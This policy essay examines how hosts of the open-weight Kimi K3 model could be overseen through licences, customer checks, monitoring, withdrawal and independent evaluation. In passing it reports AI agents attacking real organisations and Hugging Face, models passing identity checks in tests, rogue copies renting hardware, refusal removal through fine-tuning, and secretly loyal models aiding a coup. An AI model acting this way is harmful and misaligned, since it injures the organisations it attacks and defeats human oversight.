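Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, change, copy and sell the model, with a few conditions. The most important condition applies to companies that sell access to language models that gives customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months. Very large products must also display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use.

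The licence mainly covers payment and attribution. Hosts must obey the law, but the licence does not require them to identify customers, watch for misuse, report incidents or install a corrected version. Moonshot AI could add such duties to its separate agreements, whose terms are mostly private. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that the company wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. Unresolved issues included access to data and how to audit token counts. Such an audit would show how much customers used the model, but not what they used it for.

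The agreements make it easier for the US government to intervene. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information that the government cannot easily forbid. But a contract with a Chinese company is a business transaction, which officials could block on national security grounds or through sanctions.

If the government used this power to ban agreements with Moonshot AI, large American cloud companies would have to stop selling access to Kimi K3 or break its licence. Small providers and organisations with private copies could carry on because they need no agreement. The ban would therefore remove the hosts that officials can most easily supervise, leaving those they know least about still running the model.

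### Checking customers, monitoring use and withdrawing a model

A commercial host can check its customers because it has to bill them. But it can also split the work with another company so that neither has all the relevant information. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Microsoft handles identity, purchasing and billing, while Fireworks AI runs the model. According to the terms on Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page, the model is a non-Microsoft product and customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. A regulator would need to decide which company must act on a warning sign, and require the other to share what it knows.

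Monitoring conflicts with the privacy that many customers pay for. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* advertises "zero data retention", meaning the company does not keep customers' requests and answers, and DeepInfra has a similar policy. A host could still run a filter while it processes a request and store only the alerts, but it could not go back later to look for something the filter had missed. Anthropic found its models' three attacks on real organisations by reviewing old records, which a host with zero retention would not have. A compromise would be to keep encrypted records for a few weeks and open them only after a serious alert, but hospitals and law firms might object even to that.

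Some hosts also let customers train Kimi K3 further. Together AI offers several methods, including reinforcement learning on all of the model's weights. The company could in principle examine the training data and test the altered model before running it. If it did neither, a customer could use Together AI's machines to remove the model's refusals.

Withdrawing Kimi K3 is technically simple, since a host can stop the software and delete its copy. But with more than 15 providers on one marketplace, a customer who loses one can switch to another within minutes. Governments would have to reach all of the model's commercial hosts at roughly the same time, probably in several countries, to remove it from public sale. That is feasible with a few dozen companies if officials already have a list of them, a contact at each one and a law that lets them give the order, but no government is publicly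 known to have all three.

### Identity checks for rented accelerators

Most organisations that want a private copy of a very large model for a short time will rent the hardware, so rental companies are an obvious place to look for them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks already have to verify theirs, and to report those that trained certain large AI models. The department appears never to have finalised the rule. Its November 2026 rule on supplying computing power to Chinese companies is much narrower.

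Even the 2024 proposal would have missed much of the activity that matters for hosting. It did not cover American customers, and its reporting duty concerned training, so it would not have applied to a customer who only ran Kimi K3 on eight rented accelerators. The proposal also would not have covered foreign cloud companies, except those reselling American services, or anyone who had bought a server.

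Criminals can also pass an identity check by setting up a company or using somebody else's name. A rogue copy might do the same, since AI models have already got past financial services' identity checks in tests. The checks would still be worth having, because they would make renting hardware slower and riskier for a thief or a rogue copy and give investigators a name to start from when something goes wrong.

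But a rental company can know who a customer is and still know little about how well that customer controls its models. OpenAI would have passed any identity check in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A more useful rule would also require customers above a certain size to name someone who can stop their models at any hour, and would let the rental company cut the power if nobody answers.

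Organisations that run Kimi K3 on their own servers have the fewest duties. Moonshot AI's licence does not require them to tell anyone that they are running it. Banks and hospitals have regulators that could ask about AI models during ordinary inspections, but software companies and private individuals usually have no such regulator.

European law places a developer's duties on some people who modify a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties apply only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third would cost over $4 million on rented H100s. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so a private host could do it without taking on any of those duties.

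A register of every private copy of a model would be hard to enforce, and the hosts who registered might mostly be the careful ones. Governments could encourage more hosts to register by offering benefits such as prompt warnings about faults in a model and help after a break-in.

### When a few hosts become too powerful

All these rules are easier to enforce against five companies than against five thousand. But when there are only five, each has more power over the government that is supposed to supervise it.

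After Anthropic ruled out surveillance and autonomous warfare, the US Defense Department designated it a "supply-chain risk", according to Bove. Many people will sympathise with Anthropic, but a private company was deciding what a military could do with a leading technology, and the military responded by trying to hurt its business. With more suppliers, each side would have had less power over the other.

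Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a much worse outcome is possible, in which a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models uses them to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems might do their work instead. A developer might also make its models secretly loyal to one person. In this scenario the hosts control their models, so premise 5 is true, but the public is still in danger.

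A regulator that depends on a few companies may also depend on them for evidence. In June the government acted on research by Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and develops its own. Outsiders had little chance to repeat the research while the models were offline.

The July 2026 open letter on open weights reflects this worry about dependence, alongside commercial motives. Zhang reports that 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published it on 24 July to urge Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed later. By 28 July the letter had 133 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so signing did not commit a company to publishing anything.

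Nvidia has an especially clear interest in new hosts, because each one that runs a very large model needs accelerators. Data centres brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue in one recent quarter. Zhang concludes that the companies that sell computing power benefit most from Kimi K3's release, while most individuals can do little more than download the model.

Publishing the weights of Kimi K3 probably raised the number of possible hosts from one to thousands. Nearly everyone still can't host a model that large, but thousands of possible hosts are enough to prevent a single company from deciding who may use it and to let many independent groups examine it.

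Outside inspection could give the public some of the same protection without publishing the weights. METR's investigation at OpenAI was a partial example, but OpenAI set its scope. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators could generally publish their concerns without the developer's approval, as long as they did not reveal trade secrets. Developers might still look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would help only if evaluators had enough staff and money of their own, and Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

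Researchers also need more than a model's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that people who can study a model's internal calculations and train it further can find faults they would miss by only asking it questions. A developer can allow such work on its own machines without releasing the weights. Access could widen in stages, from government testers to vetted researchers and then to the public, as each group finds and reports problems.

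Staged access has a serious weakness if the developer chooses the researchers, because the developer can turn away critics or cut researchers off after an embarrassing result. An independent body could choose them instead, and the law could allow a developer to refuse someone only for stated security reasons. Independent selection matters most for new and unreleased models. Researchers who cannot examine a closed model can often study an open one of similar general ability a few months later, but they will not find faults there that came from the closed model's own training.
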